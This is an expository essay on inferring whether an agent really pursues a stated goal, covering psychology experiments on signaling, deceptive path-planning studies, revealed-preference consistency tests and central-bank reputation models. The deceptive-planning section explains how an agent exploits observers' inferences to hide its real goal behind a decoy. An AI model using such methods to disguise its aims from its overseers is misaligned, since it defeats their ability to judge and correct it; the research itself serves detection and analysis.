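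When a machine moved a sleeping Tim along the same path, nobody said the movement was Tim's goal. In a third experiment, Tim held a star and jumped toward a box marked with a star. None of the 30 viewers thought Tim simply wanted to jump. When Tim jumped toward the box and then back again, 10 of 30 thought so. Adding more jumps in each direction did not increase this share significantly, so the judgment seems to depend much more on whether the movement makes sense as a way to reach the box than on how much movement there is.

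Schachner and Carey explain this with Bayes' rule. Suppose a computer prints 16 and 64, and an observer knows that it picks numbers up to 100 at random, either from the even numbers or from the powers of two. There are 50 even numbers and 7 powers of two, so the two numbers are about 51 times as likely if it picks from the powers of two. "Tim wants to make some movement" resembles the even numbers because it fits anything Tim might do, so observers should prefer any sensible goal that also fits. This gives them a reason to distrust the trivial goal of doing whatever the agent does, which caused trouble for inverse reinforcement learning and measures of goal-directedness. They should accept such a goal only when no better one fits, as with dancing or the rules children invent in play.

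Pointless movements can also show whom someone follows. In *Infants are sensitive to the social signaling value of shared inefficient behaviors*, Bas and Mascaro (2023) showed 15-month-olds a character that copied two others, one taking the shortest route and the other a needless detour, and then approached one of them. The infants looked for 21 seconds on average when it approached the efficient character and 14 seconds when it approached the inefficient one. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the copier to prefer the inefficient character. The pattern reversed for a character that had only watched the others, with 10 seconds when it approached the efficient character and 17 when it approached the inefficient one.

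Two people may take the same short route because it is short, but they are unlikely to choose the same odd detour by chance, so a shared detour is much better evidence that one is following the other. Bas and Mascaro point out that the infants may have reacted to how unpredictable the detour was, without judging it inefficient.

### Signals that cost nothing

An action can be a signal without being inefficient. In *Guiding Inference* by Royka, Török and Jara-Ettinger (2023), 80 people moved a token across a grid to collect one of three fruits. One group only had to collect the fruit. The other also had to make the target obvious to someone who would later watch the moves one by one. If the target is five squares right and three down, and another fruit is four squares straight down, moving down first could lead to either fruit, but moving right first makes sense only for the target.

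About 94% of the paths were as short as possible, and the people who were signaling took no more steps than the others. Yet a simulated observer using inverse planning identified the signalers' targets sooner. When 41 new participants judged which of 24 paths were signals, their ratings correlated at 0.65 with how often the path came from the signaling group. These participants knew that some players had been signaling, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have noticed the signaling unprompted.

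An efficient action can therefore still be a display. For example, an employee whose boss has just criticized them for slacking can walk to the copy room by a hallway that also leads to the break room, or by one that leads only to the copy room. If the hallways are equally short, taking the second makes the employee look hardworking without adding any distance. An employee who only wants copies might take it too. Even one who takes it for show may really make the copies, since people can pursue a goal sincerely and still care how it looks.

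Signals without a detour, however, are sometimes hard to notice. *Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a sender moves a token to its own goal and must use the path to show a partner which square to go to. Senders most often stepped aside into that square and back out, and their partners then succeeded 87–88% of the time. When senders just passed through the square, partners succeeded only 42% of the time in one sample and 29% in another. The fruit collectors had an easier job because the observer could see all three possible targets.

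### Displays meant to pass as sincere

The anthropologist wants the helicopter crew to notice the signal, but someone faking commitment to a goal doesn't want the display recognized as one, and so should avoid the strange and repeated movements that people are good at spotting. People's success at recognizing signals is therefore weak evidence that they can recognize fakes. Research on deceptive path planning, in which an agent hides where it is going, comes closer to testing that ability.

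Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, designed an agent that uses people's expectation of efficiency against them. It first works out what an observer who reasons by inverse planning would believe at each point on a route. In a simplified version, the odds between two goals are

exp[(progress toward one − progress toward the other) / α],

where progress is how many steps closer the agent has come, and α is how much inefficiency the observer expects. Suppose the real goal and a decoy are both ten steps away at the start. After four steps, the agent is six steps from the decoy and eight from the real goal. With α = 1, the observer gives odds of exp(2), or 7.4 to 1, in favor of the decoy. With α = 4, the odds are only about 1.6 to 1. An observer who expects no efficiency at all is impossible to mislead, but also learns nothing from the route.

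The agent then picks a route that makes the decoy look likely for as long as possible but still ends at the real goal. Savas and colleagues tested only this kind of exaggeration, because Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa had found it more deceptive than staying ambiguous in *Deceptive Robot Motion* (2015). They showed 320 people part of a route on a 9-by-9 grid with two possible goals and asked where the agent was going. People guessed wrong ten times as often as with the shortest route, and twice as often as with routes from Dragan and colleagues' method. If the decoy had been the agent's stated objective, the agent would have seemed to be pursuing it for about half the route.

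Simply walking to the decoy first also worked well in this maze. A second study, with 240 people and four possible goals, used a maze where the decoy nearest the real goal lay on the shortest route to that goal. In that maze, going to that decoy first fooled significantly fewer people than the planned route did. *Deceptive Planning for Resource Allocation* (Chen, Savas and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to teams that spread out over several targets. Its 320 participants tended to guess targets close to the starting point, so an agent with a distant goal may be somewhat concealed even without trying to deceive.

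*Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021) reports experiments in which people who had seen a quarter of an agent's route guessed almost at random, even when the agent was honest. Wrong guesses at that stage are therefore weak evidence that deception worked. Deceptive agents still misled people who had seen three quarters of the route, which is stronger evidence.

These experiments asked people to choose among marked goals, but did not ask them whether the agent was trying to mislead them. The planning method also assumes that the agent knows how its observers reason, and Savas and colleagues left open how well it works when the agent is wrong about this. Finally, the agent has to arrive at its real goal, which ends the deception, but a policymaker who imitates a more committed one may be able to keep up the imitation for years.

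A tight deadline can prevent such a display. Savas and colleagues simulated a trip through Manhattan in which the agent had to reach its real goal on time with a probability of at least 80%. The agent went toward the decoy first when it had 40 minutes, but took the shortest route to its real goal when it had 30.

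## Consistency tests on economic choices

A budget, like a tight deadline, can limit how much an agent does just for show, because money spent on one thing can't be spent on another. Economists have used this constraint to study preferences since 1938, when Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference. If someone bought bundle x when they could have afforded bundle y, that is evidence that they prefer x to y.

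Suppose a shop sells shirts and ties. On Monday a shirt costs 1 and a tie costs 2, and a buyer takes 2 shirts and 4 ties. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the same buyer takes 4 shirts and 2 ties. They spend 10 each day. But on Monday, Tuesday's bundle would have cost only 8, so the buyer turned it down when they could have bought it with 2 left over. On Tuesday they did the same with Monday's bundle. They seem to prefer each bundle to the other, which no stable goal can explain if more clothing is always better.

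The buyer may have changed their mind overnight. To rule this out, experimenters often collect all the choices in one sitting and then carry out one at random, so that any choice might count.

### GARP and Afriat's theorem

Write xₜ for the bundle that the buyer takes at prices pₜ, and pₜ·x for what a bundle x costs at those prices. Then xₜ R xₛ means that xₛ was affordable when the buyer chose xₜ, or pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ. If xₛ was strictly cheaper, write xₜ P xₛ. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, says that no sequence of purchases forms a loop

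x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K with x_K P x₁.

The shirts and ties example is a loop of two purchases, the shortest possible. If there are only two goods, checking every pair of purchases is enough. With three or more goods, a buyer can prefer a to b, b to c and c to a without any two purchases contradicting each other, so the test also has to check longer chains of purchases.

Samuelson and his successor Hendrik Houthakker assumed that the researcher knew what the buyer would choose at every possible price. As Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019) explain in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, Sydney Afriat's contribution in 1967 was to work with a finite list of purchases. Afriat's theorem says that such a list satisfies GARP exactly when some continuous, strictly increasing utility function U explains all of it, meaning that

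pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·y implies U(xₜ) ≥ U(y)

for every purchase t and every bundle y. This is also equivalent to the existence of numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that, for every pair of purchases,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ).

Here uₜ is the utility of bundle t, and λₜ is the utility one more unit of money would have added. For the shirts and ties, the inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − 2λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 2λ₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

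The utility function must be strictly increasing for the test to rule anything out. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles could have bought anything, so a constant utility function fits every list of purchases. The zero reward causes the same problem in inverse reinforcement learning. Economists rule out this case by assuming that people prefer more to less. They also assume that the buyer is perfectly rational, so a buyer with a stable goal who makes one mistake fails the test.

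Afriat's efficiency index allows for small mistakes. It counts xₜ as preferred to xₛ only if the buyer could have afforded xₛ with a fraction e of what they spent, that is, if e(pₜ·xₜ) ≥ pₜ·xₛ. The index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, the buyer spent 10 when the other bundle cost 8. At any e above 0.8, the other bundle still costs less than the reduced budget, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 the two are equal and the contradiction disappears, so the index is 0.8. Roughly, the buyer wasted up to 20% of the money. Economists often accept an index of 0.95 or more as close enough to consistent. Hal Varian, who suggested that threshold, admitted that he chose it mainly for sentimental reasons.

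### How often a random buyer passes

Buyers in this shop contradict themselves only if they spend more than two thirds of their money on the more expensive item each day. Suppose a buyer has no goal and is equally likely to choose any split of the money (ignoring that ties are sold whole). The probability of spending that much on the more expensive item is one third each day, so this buyer fails the test only one time in nine. A consistent buyer always passes and a random one passes eight times in nine, so passing is very weak evidence and multiplies the odds in favor of consistency by only 9/8.

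Gary Becker described this random chooser in 1962. In 1987, Stephen Bronars used it to measure the power of a test, which is the probability that the test detects a buyer who isn't maximizing anything. Bronars's index is the share of random choosers who violate GARP. It is 11% for the two purchases, and it rises if the buyer makes more purchases.

| Purchases at each set of prices | Random buyers caught | Odds multiplier from passing |
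|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 2 | 31% | 1.4 |
| 5 | 75% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 97% | 29 |

More purchases don't make the test more informative if the budget lines never cross. If the buyer had more than 20 to spend on Tuesday and spent it all, they could have bought anything they could afford on Monday, but Monday's budget wouldn't have covered what they bought on Tuesday, so no pair of choices could violate GARP. This is a practical problem with yearly data on household spending, because incomes tend to grow while relative prices stay fairly stable.

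A test's power also depends on which options people actually choose, and Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013) object in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* that Bronars's index ignores this. If two budget lines cross far from anything real buyers choose, the test would rarely detect an inconsistent buyer, even if it detected many buyers who choose at random. One of their alternatives simulates participants by drawing each choice from those that real participants made on the same budget. They compare the two methods using two experiments. In one, students divided money between themselves and someone else, and in the other, people traded the size of a prize against the chance of winning it.

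| | Sharing | Gambling |
|---|---|---|
| Random choosers who violate GARP | 75% | 91% |
| Artificial participants who violate GARP | 77% | 75% |
| Real participants who violated GARP | 9% | 44% |

Bronars's index makes the gambling experiment look much more demanding than the sharing experiment, but the artificial participants suggest that the two were about equally demanding. The artificial participants may still exaggerate the tests' power, because each can combine a selfish person's choice on one budget with a generous person's choice on another. When Andreoni and colleagues drew choices mostly from participants who had chosen similarly on the other budgets, the share of violations in the sharing experiment fell from 77% to 36%. A test can therefore be good at detecting inconsistency in choices combined from different people but poor at detecting slight inconsistency in one person's choices.

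Another of their measures, the Afriat power index, applies to a single buyer who has passed. It measures how much larger the budgets would have to be before the choices contradicted each other. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 10 each day takes 4 shirts and 3 ties on Monday, then 3 shirts and 4 ties on Tuesday. On each day, the other day's bundle would have cost 11. Budgets 10% larger would put the choices on the edge of a contradiction, so the index is 1.1. A buyer who takes 10 shirts on Monday and 10 ties on Tuesday has an index of 2, because the other bundle would have cost 20. This buyer was far from failing, so passing is weaker evidence of consistency. If an index between 0.95 and 1.05 counts as a good result on a demanding test, 82% of the participants in the sharing experiment had a good result. Another 16% faced tests that were too easy for them, and 2% failed badly.

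Andreoni and colleagues also propose adding random noise to a person's choices until violations appear, and comparing the position of each budget line with the best position it could have had. Hjertstrand (2019), in *Power Against Random Expenditure Allocation for Revealed Preference Tests*, instead models the buyer as spending a fraction λ of the money at random and the rest as observed, and plots how the rate of violations rises as λ goes from 0 to 1. None of these methods determines which kind of inconsistency to expect in a real buyer, so the observer still has to choose one.

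### Reversing the burden of proof

Most of these tests presume that a buyer is rational until the purchases contradict each other. Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021), in *Are consumers rational?*, instead presume that the buyer chooses at random unless there is strong evidence against it. Their random buyer may favor some mixtures of goods over others, but ignores prices and the budget when choosing.

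If someone chooses mixtures of goods at random, every order of the mixtures is equally likely. The researcher shuffles the mixtures among the fixed budgets and computes Afriat's index for each order. The p-value is the share of orders, including the real one, whose index is at least as high as the real index. In a made-up example with nine purchases, the index was high, at 0.984, but 2.49% of the 362,880 possible orders did as well or better. The researcher could therefore reject random choice at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

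This test is inconclusive with two purchases, because there are only two possible orders and the p-value is at least one half. Five purchases have 120 possible orders, so five is the minimum needed to reject random choice at the 1% level.

Cherchye and colleagues applied the test to another sharing experiment, in which each participant made 50 choices. They rejected random choice at the 1% level for 72% of participants who divided money between two people and 83% of those who divided it among three. They then tested 494 grocery shoppers, using each shopper's purchases across 430 goods over up to 26 four-week periods. The shoppers' average index was 0.95, which meets the usual standard for near-rationality, yet the test rejected random choice for only 10% of them. A high index is therefore poor evidence of a goal unless random shopping would have produced a lower index.

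A buyer who fails to beat the shuffles may still have a goal. Someone who wants only complete pairs of shoes buys left and right shoes in equal numbers at any prices, and one of Cherchye and colleagues' random buyers might do the same. They also describe a household in which Ann always buys two units of cereal for each unit of milk, Bob always buys the reverse, and chance decides who shops. Ann and Bob both know what they want, but the household's purchases are random by this definition. The same could happen with a government whose ministers take turns making decisions.

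### How many purchases are enough

In *A Frequentist Approach to Revealed Preference Analysis*, Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli Moretti (2026) compare a shopper who passes GARP on ten grocery trips to a student who passes a ten-question multiple-choice exam by guessing. They ask how many purchases an observer needs to detect a buyer whose behavior differs from that of every rational buyer by at least a given amount.

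Their answer assumes that a small change in prices or income causes only a limited change in what the buyer takes. If the observer samples enough prices at random, any rule that fits the purchases must then be close to the buyer's real rule, even at prices the observer hasn't seen. So if the real rule is far from every rational one, no rational rule will fit, and the test will reject rationality. With ℓ goods, the number of purchases that guarantees this grows roughly as 1/ε^(ℓ+3), where ε is the distance the observer wants to detect. For four goods, halving ε multiplies that number by about 128.

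Much smaller samples were enough in simulations by Gauthier and colleagues, which also used four goods. The simulated buyers departed from rationality by between 0.02 and 0.25 on a different scale. According to the curve they fitted, detecting 90% of these buyers took about 85 purchases for the smallest departures and 27 for the largest. For a narrower hypothesis, that the buyer maximizes expected utility in a gamble, the numbers were about 19 and 5. The simulated prices varied more than real ones usually do, which made the departures easier to detect. Gauthier and colleagues describe their results as mainly theoretical, since an observer would need to know how sharply the buyer responds to prices before using the guarantee.

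Adding more goods can make a fixed number of purchases less informative. Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, give an example with two budgets in which 82% of possible pairs of choices satisfy GARP with two goods and 95% with three. They prove that the share approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows, as long as prices keep varying enough between goods. To violate GARP, a buyer has to concentrate spending on goods that were relatively cheap on another occasion. With hundreds of goods, nearly all ways of dividing the money spread it too evenly for that. More purchases slow the loss of power but do not prevent it.

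Cherchye and colleagues' simulations seem to contradict this. With eight purchases, their test at the 5% level recognized 22% of nearly rational buyers when there were two goods and 98% when there were sixteen. The results probably differ because the two papers define random choice differently. Crawford and Tian count every division of the money equally, so most of their random baskets contain a little of everything. Cherchye and colleagues shuffle the buyer's own baskets among the budgets, and these lopsided baskets are more likely to conflict when matched with the wrong budgets.

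### Children choosing snacks

*GARP for Kids* (Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, 2001) tested whether children choose consistently. The participants were 31 second graders (about 7 years old), 42 sixth graders (about 11) and 55 undergraduates. Each was given 11 lists of three to seven bundles, made up of bags of potato chips and boxes of juice, and circled their favorite bundle on each list. They had time to go back and change their answers. The experimenters then picked one list, offered a last chance to change the choice, and handed over the chosen snacks. For comparison, a computer made random choices, picking each option in proportion to how often the participants had chosen it.

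| Group | No violations | Average violations | Average Afriat index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders | 26% | 4.3 | 0.93 |
| Sixth graders | 62% | 2.1 | 0.96 |
| Undergraduates | 65% | 2.0 | 0.94 |
| Random choices | 2% | 8.3 | 0.75 |

Second graders had perfect records 13 times as often as random choosers, so even the youngest children were not picking at random. Consistency improved between the ages of 7 and 11 and hardly changed after that. Among the 37 sixth graders whose mathematics test scores were known, those with better scores did not commit significantly fewer violations. Harbaugh and colleagues warn against concluding that only 26% of second graders can choose rationally, because more people in every group would have failed a harder test, and fewer would have failed an easier one.

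Harbaugh and colleagues chose the undergraduates to replace an earlier comparison group of graduate students and faculty in economics, who knew about revealed preference. The economists said afterwards that they had cared more about avoiding embarrassing violations than about getting the snacks they liked. Most chose bundles at the ends of the lists because they knew this would satisfy GARP, so they got perfect scores by trying to look consistent. Those who did not use this trick committed some violations.

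### Testing the stated objective itself

Passing GARP shows that some goal fits the choices, but not which one. More than a quarter of the participants in Andreoni and colleagues' sharing experiment kept all the money every time. Those choices are perfectly consistent, so a participant who made them while claiming to care about the other person would still have passed. The same purchases can even fit two kinds of aim, since *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that GARP characterizes both getting the most from a budget and getting what one wants at the lowest cost. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that the language model GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997 on Afriat's index in a set of budgeting tasks, but this score doesn't show what goal its choices served.

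When the buyer has stated an objective, the observer can work out what that objective would have chosen. Cherchye and colleagues define a nearly rational buyer as one whose every purchase satisfies

U(xₜ) ≥ the highest U available for e(pₜ·xₜ).

They use this to test whether any suitable U exists. An observer can instead put the stated objective in place of U and find the largest e that works for every purchase. For each purchase, there is a smallest fraction of the money spent that would have achieved the objective equally well, and e is the lowest of these fractions. Afriat's index is the highest score that any continuous, strictly increasing goal with the usual taste for variety could get, so the difference between the two scores measures how much worse the stated objective fits the purchases than the best such goal.

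Suppose the buyers of shirts and ties say they want as many different outfits as possible, where an outfit is one shirt with one tie. The 2 shirts and 4 ties bought on Monday cost 10 and make 8 outfits. Buying 4 shirts and 2 ties would also have made 8 outfits but cost only 8, so the score is 8/10, or 0.8. The table compares this objective with another, owning as many items as possible.

| Monday, then Tuesday | Afriat's index | Most outfits | Most items |
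|---|---|---|---|
| 2 shirts and 4 ties, then 4 and 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 4 shirts and 3 ties, then 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.7 |
| 10 shirts, then 10 ties | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first buyer's purchases are inconsistent, but no rival goal of the usual kind explains them better than wanting outfits does, so they give no reason to suspect another goal. The third buyer satisfies GARP perfectly but has no outfits. If this buyer claims to want outfits, the problem is a different goal or a serious misunderstanding rather than inconsistency.

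The direct test is also much harder to pass by chance. A random buyer has about a one in ten chance of scoring at least 0.95 on outfits, because that requires spending between about 34% and 66% of the money on shirts on both days. The same buyer satisfies GARP eight times in nine. Cherchye and colleagues found a similar advantage when they tested the grocery shoppers for a narrower class of goals, in which each unit of money left over is worth the same to the shopper. They could then reject random choice at the 1% level for 24% of the shoppers instead of 10%.

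A high score can still come from habit. Someone who always spends half their money on shirts and half on ties, without thinking about outfits, gets a perfect score at any prices because that split happens to make the most outfits. Changing the prices again would not expose the habit, but giving the buyer five ties before they shop on Monday would. A buyer who wants the most outfits should then spend all 10 on shirts, which makes 50 outfits, while one who still splits the money evenly ends up with 37.5.

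## Central banks and the problem of imitated commitment

Unlike most shoppers, a central bank can gain a lot by convincing observers that it has a particular goal. If people believe that it will keep inflation low, firms and workers settle for smaller increases in prices and wages, which makes low inflation easier to achieve. A bank that isn't committed to low inflation therefore has a reason to act as if it were, and the public has to judge from the bank's record whether the commitment is real.

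### The gain from surprise inflation

Unexpected inflation can raise output and employment for a while, and it reduces the real value of government debt. But as Barro and Gordon (1983) explain in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, a central bank can't keep surprising people who understand its incentives, because they will expect the inflation.

Barro (1986), in *Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy with Incomplete Information*, writes the cost to society in each period as

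cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation that people expected. The number a measures the harm from inflation, and b measures the benefit of a surprise. Whatever people expect, the cost is lowest when inflation is b/a. With a = 1 and b = 10, that is 10%.

| | Inflation of 0% | Inflation of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| People expect 0% | 0 | −50 |
| People expect 10% | 100 | 50 |

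In both rows, the cost is 50 lower with 10% inflation than with zero inflation, so a policymaker that decides afresh each period will choose 10%. People foresee this and expect 10%, so the cost is 50 in every period. If they had believed a promise of zero inflation and the policymaker had kept it, the cost would have been zero. This policymaker wants the same things as the public, but it cannot bind itself to keep a promise.

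### Learning from a record that can be copied

*Inflation and Reputation* (Backus and Driffill, 1985) and a paper by Barro model a public that doesn't know which of two types of policymaker it has. The committed type always delivers zero inflation. The uncommitted type may copy it for a while, because a good reputation keeps expected inflation down. Both papers adapt a theory of reputation from game theory.

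Let α be the probability that people give to the committed type, and p the probability that an uncommitted one copies it this period. After a period of low inflation, Bayes' rule gives

new α = α / (α + (1 − α)p).

Each period of low inflation multiplies the odds of commitment by 1/p. The table starts from a probability of 20%.

| Imitator copies | Odds multiplier | After one period | After three periods | Periods needed to pass 90% |
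|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 20% | 20% | Never |
| 80% of the time | 1.25 | 24% | 33% | 17 |
| 20% of the time | 5 | 56% | 97% | 3 |

If the imitator always copies the committed policymaker, the public learns nothing from a good record, as with the mouse that seeks cheese only while watched. But a single period of high inflation reduces α to zero, no matter how long the good record was, because a committed policymaker would never have allowed it.

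### Why late behavior says more

People cannot observe p, so they have to infer it from the imitator's incentives. If everyone knows which period will be the policymaker's last, an uncommitted policymaker is certain to inflate in that period because it has no later expectations to protect. As that period approaches, it also has less reason to avoid inflating. The next table shows Barro's equilibrium for the costs above, starting from a 20% probability of commitment and giving future costs the same weight as present ones.

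| Period, if inflation has been low so far | Belief in commitment at the start | Imitator copies | Expected inflation | Odds multiplier from low inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth from last and earlier | 20% | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Third from last | 20% | 75% | 2% | 1.33 |
| Second from last | 25% | 33% | 5% | 3 |
| Last | 50% | 0% | 5% | Infinite |

In the second-to-last period, the imitator can inflate, with a loss of 0 now and 50 in the last period, when people know its type. Or it can copy, with a loss of 50 now because inflation is lower than people expected, and then inflate in the last period with a loss of 0. Both options total 50, so it is willing to choose at random. If people were sure which option it would choose, the other would be better.

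An early record of low inflation is therefore almost no evidence of a central bank's commitment, but low inflation in the last period is conclusive. Low inflation in that period is a costly signal, an action that an insincere agent would lose too much by copying.

Expected inflation stays at 5% in the last two periods even though belief in commitment doubles. People trust the policymaker more, but they know that an imitator is now more likely to stop imitating, and the two effects cancel out. Barro found this puzzling. A committed policymaker therefore has to keep delivering less inflation than people expect, which can cause a recession. Backus and Driffill likewise conclude that attempts to reduce inflation may lead to recession even if prices adjust freely.

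In *Rational Expectations and Policy Credibility Following a Change in Regime* (1985), Backus and Driffill let the public act strategically too, so that both sides randomize and learn about each other. Barro objects that this might suit a single union bargaining for a whole economy, but not many separate people who each just want an accurate forecast.

Whether imitation breaks down also depends on how patient the policymaker is and whether there is a last period. An uncommitted policymaker that gives next period's costs half the weight of today's, or less, never imitates a committed one. A more patient one can imitate forever if there is no last period, in which case the public never learns its type but still gets low inflation. Barro warns against simply equating the last period with the end of a term of office, since departing officials may have other reasons to behave well.

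### What people believed about the Federal Reserve

Matthes (2013), in *Figuring Out the Fed*, estimated what American firms and households believed about the Federal Reserve between 1960 and 2005. In the model, firms and households imagine two central banks, one that makes a plan and sticks to it and one that decides afresh every quarter. They work out what interest rate each would have set and use Bayes' rule to judge which better matches the actual rates of the past ten years. Matthes estimated the two banks' goals mainly by how well the resulting expectations explained actual inflation and output. The estimated inflation target was about 2% for the committed bank and about 5.5% for the other, which also put over seven times as much weight on output.

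The estimated probability of the committed bank fell close to zero in the 1960s and stayed there until 1980, when the Fed under Paul Volcker was trying to bring inflation down. It then rose, with large swings over the next 15 years, and fell again toward the end of the period.

These are estimates of beliefs, and Matthes did not model how the Fed made its decisions. The estimates also don't isolate commitment, because the two imaginary banks have different goals. A version in which the banks differed only in commitment fitted the data worse. The public in this model never suspects imitation, since neither bank considers how its actions affect what people believe.

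*The Rise, Fall and Stabilization of U.S. Inflation* (King and Lu, 2021) instead uses professional forecasts of inflation. A temporary price shock should affect forecasts for the next quarter more than forecasts for three quarters ahead, while a bad reputation has a more lasting effect. By comparing the two forecasts, King and Lu estimated both the shock and how likely forecasters thought it was that the policymaker was committed. This probability was about 0.7 in 1968, 0.1 in early 1981 and over 0.9 in 2005. Their *Evolving Reputation for Commitment* (2025) uses a different statistical method and finds that the probability fell almost to zero by the end of 1980.

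The 2021 paper also calculated the inflation rate each type would have aimed for and compared it with actual inflation, which it had not used to estimate reputation. Through 1980, actual inflation was on average only 0.13 percentage points above the uncommitted type's aim, but 1.5 points above the committed type's. From 1981 on, it was 0.02 points above the committed type's aim and 1 point below the uncommitted type's.

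Forecasters usually predicted too little inflation before 1980 and too much afterwards. Such long runs of errors in one direction can occur even when people forecast rationally, as in Barro's model. While a committed policymaker keeps inflation at zero, people sensibly allow for the chance that the policymaker is an imitator who will lapse, so they repeatedly overestimate inflation.

One lapse does not prove a lack of commitment in King and Lu's model, because policymakers control inflation imperfectly, with a typical error of 1.2 percentage points. Suppose the committed type aims for 2% and the uncommitted type for 3%. Inflation of 3.5% would only halve the odds that the policymaker is committed, and inflation of 2% would raise them by about 40%. If the uncommitted type aimed for 6% instead, inflation of 2% would multiply the odds by about 260.

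The gap between the two aims depends on reputation. With the numbers in the 2021 paper, the uncommitted type aims for about 2% inflation when people expect 1.5%, but for about 5.3% when they expect 5%. A good reputation keeps expectations low, so the two types behave similarly and the public learns little from watching them. An uncommitted policymaker who starts with a good reputation may therefore lose it only slowly, which is how King and Lu explain the gradual rise of inflation before 1980.

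King and Lu's uncommitted policymaker cares only about the current period, so it never imitates commitment to protect its reputation. The results are evidence that the Fed after 1981 was not short-sighted in this way, but a patient imitator could have produced the same low inflation. King and Lu also assumed that a new regime began with each Fed chair, and they chose the break in 1981 after seeing the whole history. In 2006, Primiceri explained the same history by policymakers' learning about the economy. On that account, the Fed of the 1970s may have wanted low inflation but misjudged how to get it.

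Private records offer a partial check on these models. Romer and Romer (2024), in *Lessons from History for Successful Disinflation*, read the minutes and transcripts of Fed meetings from nine occasions since the Second World War when the Fed set out to reduce inflation. The speakers expected these records to stay confidential for at least several years, so they had less reason to perform for the public. Romer and Romer judged the Fed's commitment to be strong in 1958, 1979 and 1981, and weak in 1968, 1974 and 1978. Inflation fell substantially after the strong commitments, but after the weak ones it fell little or soon rebounded, mainly because the Fed gave up too early.

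Newspapers reported much of this difference in commitment at the time, but professional inflation forecasts hardly changed around those reports. This is evidence against the idea that visible commitment quickly lowers expected inflation, though forecasters may have been waiting for actions. Romer and Romer date strong commitment from October 1979, more than a year earlier than King and Lu do. The Romers knew how each attempt had ended, which may have influenced how they read the records.

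### How votes change with tenure

The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee each vote on the interest rate, and the Bank publishes their votes. Hansen and McMahon (2016), in *First Impressions Matter*, used 1,246 votes from 1997 to 2009 to test whether members act tougher on inflation when they are new. In their theory, a new member who votes for a high rate looks tough, which lowers the inflation people expect later. Members who care more about output benefit more from this, so they should exaggerate their toughness more.

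After adjusting for differences between members and between meetings, Hansen and McMahon found that members who had served in more than 18 meetings were 9.2 percentage points less likely to vote for the higher of the two rates under consideration. They also estimated how sure members had to be that the economy was in an inflationary state before they would vote for the higher rate. New members required odds of 0.87 on average (a probability of about 47%), while veterans required odds of 3.17 (about 76%).

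They then divided the members by how often they voted for the higher rate, first using only votes cast as veterans and then using all votes. The table gives the odds that each group required, with the corresponding probabilities in brackets.

| Group | New members | Veterans |
|---|---|---|
| Tough on inflation, by veteran votes | 0.33 (25%) | 1.58 (61%) |
| Tolerant of inflation, by veteran votes | 1.52 (60%) | 11.22 (92%) |
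| Tough on inflation, by all votes | 0.30 (23%) | 0.68 (40%) |
| Tolerant of inflation, by all votes | 2.45 (71%) | 18.28 (95%) |

The required odds rose much more for the tolerant members, as the theory predicts. Under the first division, however, the required probability rose slightly less for them than for the other members. That division is also biased toward finding a larger change in the tolerant group, because anyone who happened to vote for low rates as a veteran would count as tolerant. The second division is less open to this problem and shows a larger rise for tolerant members in both odds and probabilities.

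Hansen and McMahon considered several other explanations. Members' votes could have changed without any signaling if they had become better at reading the economy, but the estimated accuracy of their private judgments hardly changed. If they had been learning the same facts about the economy, their standards should have converged, but those standards moved apart. New members might also be reluctant to disagree with their colleagues, and veterans were 16 percentage points more likely to dissent. Hansen and McMahon doubt that this is the main reason, partly because the committee expects its members to vote independently. Still, we cannot tell from the votes alone why a new member was tough.

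Most of the change came after the first year, and members did not vote differently as the end of a term approached. In Barro's model, by contrast, the imitator gives up near the end, but these terms were renewable, so the end of a term was not necessarily the end of a member's service. Later votes should still reveal more about a member's preferences, because in the theory new members of every kind lean toward toughness. Signaling toughness may even have served the committee's stated objective. In five-year simulations, a committee whose members signaled made 4.0 wrong decisions on average, compared with 6.3 for one whose members didn't.

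### Reputation for responding to shocks

People may trust a central bank's long-run inflation target and still doubt how hard it will fight a temporary rise in inflation if doing so means a recession. *Reassessing Central Bank Reputation* (Caravello, Carrasco and Martínez-Bruera, 2025) models this doubt, as do Bocola and colleagues (2025). In the paper's model, the bank gives inflation a fixed priority relative to output, and the public learns about this priority from how the bank responds to shocks.

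If people think the bank is tough, a shock raises their inflation expectations less, so the bank can control inflation more easily. This gives it a reason to respond more strongly than it would if nobody were learning from its actions. A bank that people see as soft will respond more strongly than they expect, while one they see as very tough will respond less strongly than they expect and let its reputation for toughness weaken. In most plausible cases, the reputation it aims for is tougher than its true preferences. An observer who assumes its responses reflect those preferences will therefore tend to overestimate how much it cares about inflation.

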